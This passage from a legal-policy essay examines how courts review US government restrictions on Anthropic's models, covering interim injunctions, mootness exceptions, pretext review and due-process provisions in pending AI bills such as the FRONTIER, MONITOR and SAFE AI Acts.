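*CASA* makes little difference to a lab that an agency has restricted by name, because an order protecting the lab removes the whole restriction, but it matters much more to customers. When Legion LegalTech sued over Fable 5, the export law's exemption from the APA was an obstacle to vacatur, so Legion would probably have needed an injunction. A judge could have let Anthropic serve Legion's Canadian developers, but Anthropic would still have faced penalties for serving any other foreigner and might have kept the model unavailable to everyone.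 Legion could have argued that complete relief required suspending the entire order. The government would have replied that Anthropic could restore access for one customer.

### Relief before judgment

A court can block a restriction while it considers the case. The judge normally asks whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, and how interim relief would affect the government and the public. These decisions often matter more than the final ruling, as the dates suggest:

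| | California case | D.C. Circuit case | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction began | 27 February | 3 March | 12 June |
| Challenger sued | 9 March | 9 March | 23 June (Legion) |
| Interim ruling | Measures blocked after 17 days | Relief refused in April | None |
| Final ruling | 27 August, 171 days after filing | 25 September, 200 days after filing | None; Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June |

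The same dispute produced opposite interim rulings. In its April order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Financial losses do not usually count as irreparable, because a defendant can repay them, but Anthropic had no way to recover its losses from the government.

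The judges nevertheless thought the harm was limited. Dario Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told staff that Claude was now second in the app store. Anthropic also had not shown that the designation had stopped it from speaking during the lawsuit. The judges weighed this limited harm against "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations" during a war. They did not decide who was likely to win, and left open the government's argument that the supply-chain statute does not allow interim relief at all. They agreed to hear the case quickly, on 19 May, but the decision took another four months.

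The panel was right to be cautious about forcing the military to use software it does not trust, but interim relief can avoid that. Judge Lin's injunction let the Pentagon drop Claude from its own systems, and the D.C. Circuit could have considered similar terms. Products that contractors supply to the Pentagon posed a harder problem, because suspending the designation would have let contractors keep using Claude in them.

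Interim relief can also hide the harm it prevents. The government argued against a permanent injunction by pointing to how well Anthropic had done since March, when Judge Lin blocked the measures. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the full measures would cost the company several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

If Anthropic had challenged the June export order in court on Monday 15 June and obtained an injunction as fast as it did in March, the ruling would have come on 2 July, by which time Fable 5 was back online. A judgment also would not necessarily have released Anthropic from its promise to coordinate future launches.

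### When the restriction ends first

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If an agency withdraws a restriction and a ruling would no longer make any practical difference, the case is moot and the judge must dismiss it. Without this rule, an agency that corrected a mistake would still have to defend it in court.

The **voluntary-cessation exception** stops defendants from using this rule to escape judgment. A defendant that drops a challenged practice must make it "absolutely clear" that the practice will not return. The government could not meet that test in California because it kept defending the ban and would not agree to a binding order against it. Commerce would have had a better argument about Fable 5 because of the new safety filter.

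A second exception covers disputes that are **capable of repetition but too short to review**. The challenger must show that the restriction ended too soon for a court to decide the case, and that the challenger can reasonably expect the same treatment again. In 2016 the Supreme Court applied this exception to government contracts that suppliers had completed in less than two years, so an eighteen-day restriction is clearly short enough.

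Whether Anthropic could expect the same treatment depends on how a judge describes the dispute. The government would argue that each model is a separate case. Anthropic would say it is challenging Commerce's practice of shutting down models by letter without showing the lab its evidence. Anthropic's description seems fairer for a due process claim, because the lab's right to an answer does not depend on the model. It works less well for pretext, since officials may give a false reason for one order and an honest one for the next.

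### Can the government simply act again?

Usually it can, but its options depend on why it lost:

| Why the government lost | What it can do next |
|---|---|
| It gave no notice | Show the company the unclassified evidence, consider its reply and decide again |
| It explained its decision badly | Reconsider and issue a new order with better reasons |
| Its stated reason was contrived | Issue a new order for a reason on which it really relies |
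| The statute did not allow the order | Use a different statute, or ask Congress for one |
| It punished protected speech | Act only if it would have done so without the speech |

Under Judge Lin's reading of § 3252, the Pentagon would need new facts about Anthropic, not just a better memo, to revive the designation.

But the Pentagon already had the § 4713 designation, which Judge Lin could not review. After the California ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon "and for the Defense Industrial Base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A designation did remain, but it did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit had noted in April. A contractor who read only Michael's post could easily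 have missed that limit and dropped Claude altogether, as Hegseth had unlawfully demanded.

An injunction against one measure also does not stop the government from imposing others. Commerce was already a defendant under Judge Lin's March injunction when it restricted Fable 5 in June. The injunction covered only the February and March measures, so the export order did not violate it on its face. This sequence does not show that Commerce was continuing the Pentagon's quarrel, but if it was, Anthropic would have had to prove that with new evidence about different officials, probably in a new lawsuit. Judges are reluctant to issue a broad order such as "do not retaliate again", because officials must be able to tell from an injunction exactly what it forbids.

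### Does pretext review make officials more honest?

Benjamin Eidelson makes the democratic case for such review in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021). He sees the census and DACA rulings as making officials answer publicly for their decisions. If an official has to give the real reason for a restriction, voters and Congress can object to it. On this view, a finding of pretext is useful even if the agency later reaches the same result, because the agency must then defend that result honestly.

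Other research suggests that officials respond to judges in less helpful ways. Wendy Wagner's *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) argued that agencies presented policy choices about chemicals as if science had settled them, partly because courts defer to technical expertise. An official who dislikes a lab could similarly justify restricting its model by citing a cyber test that was accurate but had little to do with the decision.

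Agencies may also switch to methods that courts rarely review. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst (1990) found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* that the federal road safety agency shifted from making general rules to recalling defective cars, in large part because of how courts treated its rules. The equivalent in AI would be phoning a lab to ask it to delay a launch, which officials have a reason to do if judges examine written orders strictly and cannot review phone calls.

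In *Proposing a Place for Politics in Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (2009), Kathryn Watts proposed that courts accept some political reasons, though not raw partisanship, if agencies disclose them. Agencies would then have less incentive to hide those reasons. An agency could write openly, for example, that the President wants more control over military suppliers. Mark Seidenfeld disagreed in *The Irrelevance of Politics for Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (2012). He thought judges should examine whether an agency's analysis supports its decision, and that a President's preference cannot fill a gap in that analysis. Watts's approach would probably produce franker memos, but it could not excuse retaliation for speech, which the Constitution forbids even if an official admits it.

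Pretext cases also require judges to decide whether to believe politicians. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, found that appeals court judges were more likely to uphold agency decisions that matched the politics of the party that appointed them. The votes on Anthropic partly follow that pattern. President Biden appointed Judge Lin, and Trump appointed Judges Katsas and Rao. But President George H. W. Bush appointed Judge Henderson, who dissented. Four judges are far too few to prove a pattern, and they were applying two different statutes.

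The theory that courts teach officials to hide their motives does not fit the events of 2026 especially well. Hegseth published his grievances seven years after the census ruling, when any government lawyer could have warned him against it. Lutnick gave no facts in his June letter, which he issued under a law exempt from the APA. He seems more like an official who does not expect review than one who has learned to disguise his reasons. The requests to OpenAI are better evidence for the theory, since so little about them is public.

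Abolishing pretext review would be a poor response to these objections, because it would protect officials who invent reasons without helping those who record honest ones. But judges can often do more good by checking facts than by examining motives. For example, no one had to prove a motive before the Pentagon dropped its claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down mid-operation.

### What the pending AI bills would change

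Congress could solve some of these problems by providing for review in any law that lets the government restrict a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from late 2026, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The July version of the **FRONTIER Act**, from Rep. Lori Trahan, had the most detailed protections. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days. The Commerce Secretary would need a written finding that states its basis. The lab could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas under the APA the challenger usually has to show that an order is unlawful. The lab could then go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeal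 to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

Those rules would have improved the Fable 5 dispute considerably, because Lutnick would have had to state his basis at the start. But an 18-day restriction could still end before a court ruled. Testing an order by disobeying it would be risky, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

To stop federal officials from using laws with weaker safeguards, the July version would also have made this procedure their only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this could create a new reason for pretext. An official who feared a catastrophe and wanted to avoid the hearing could cite foreign espionage instead and use export controls. A court would then have to decide which danger actually motivated the official. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these provisions may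 have changed.

The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Courts can review a formal refusal much more easily than an informal request to wait, which would help challengers. But delay would hurt labs more than it does now, when they can release a model unless officials stop them. Under a licensing law, the model would stay off the market while the lab sued, and a judge who found the refusal pretextual might only tell the agency to reconsider the application.

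The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. The announcement does not explain what hearing a company would get or how strong the Secretary's evidence would have to be.

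Even if a bill does not mention courts, the APA would normally let them review the Commerce Department's final decisions under any of these laws, unless Congress added an exemption like the one for export controls.

Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, while most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If the right to a hearing were among the delayed measures, a lab whose model was halted in the first year would have to rely on the APA and the Constitution.
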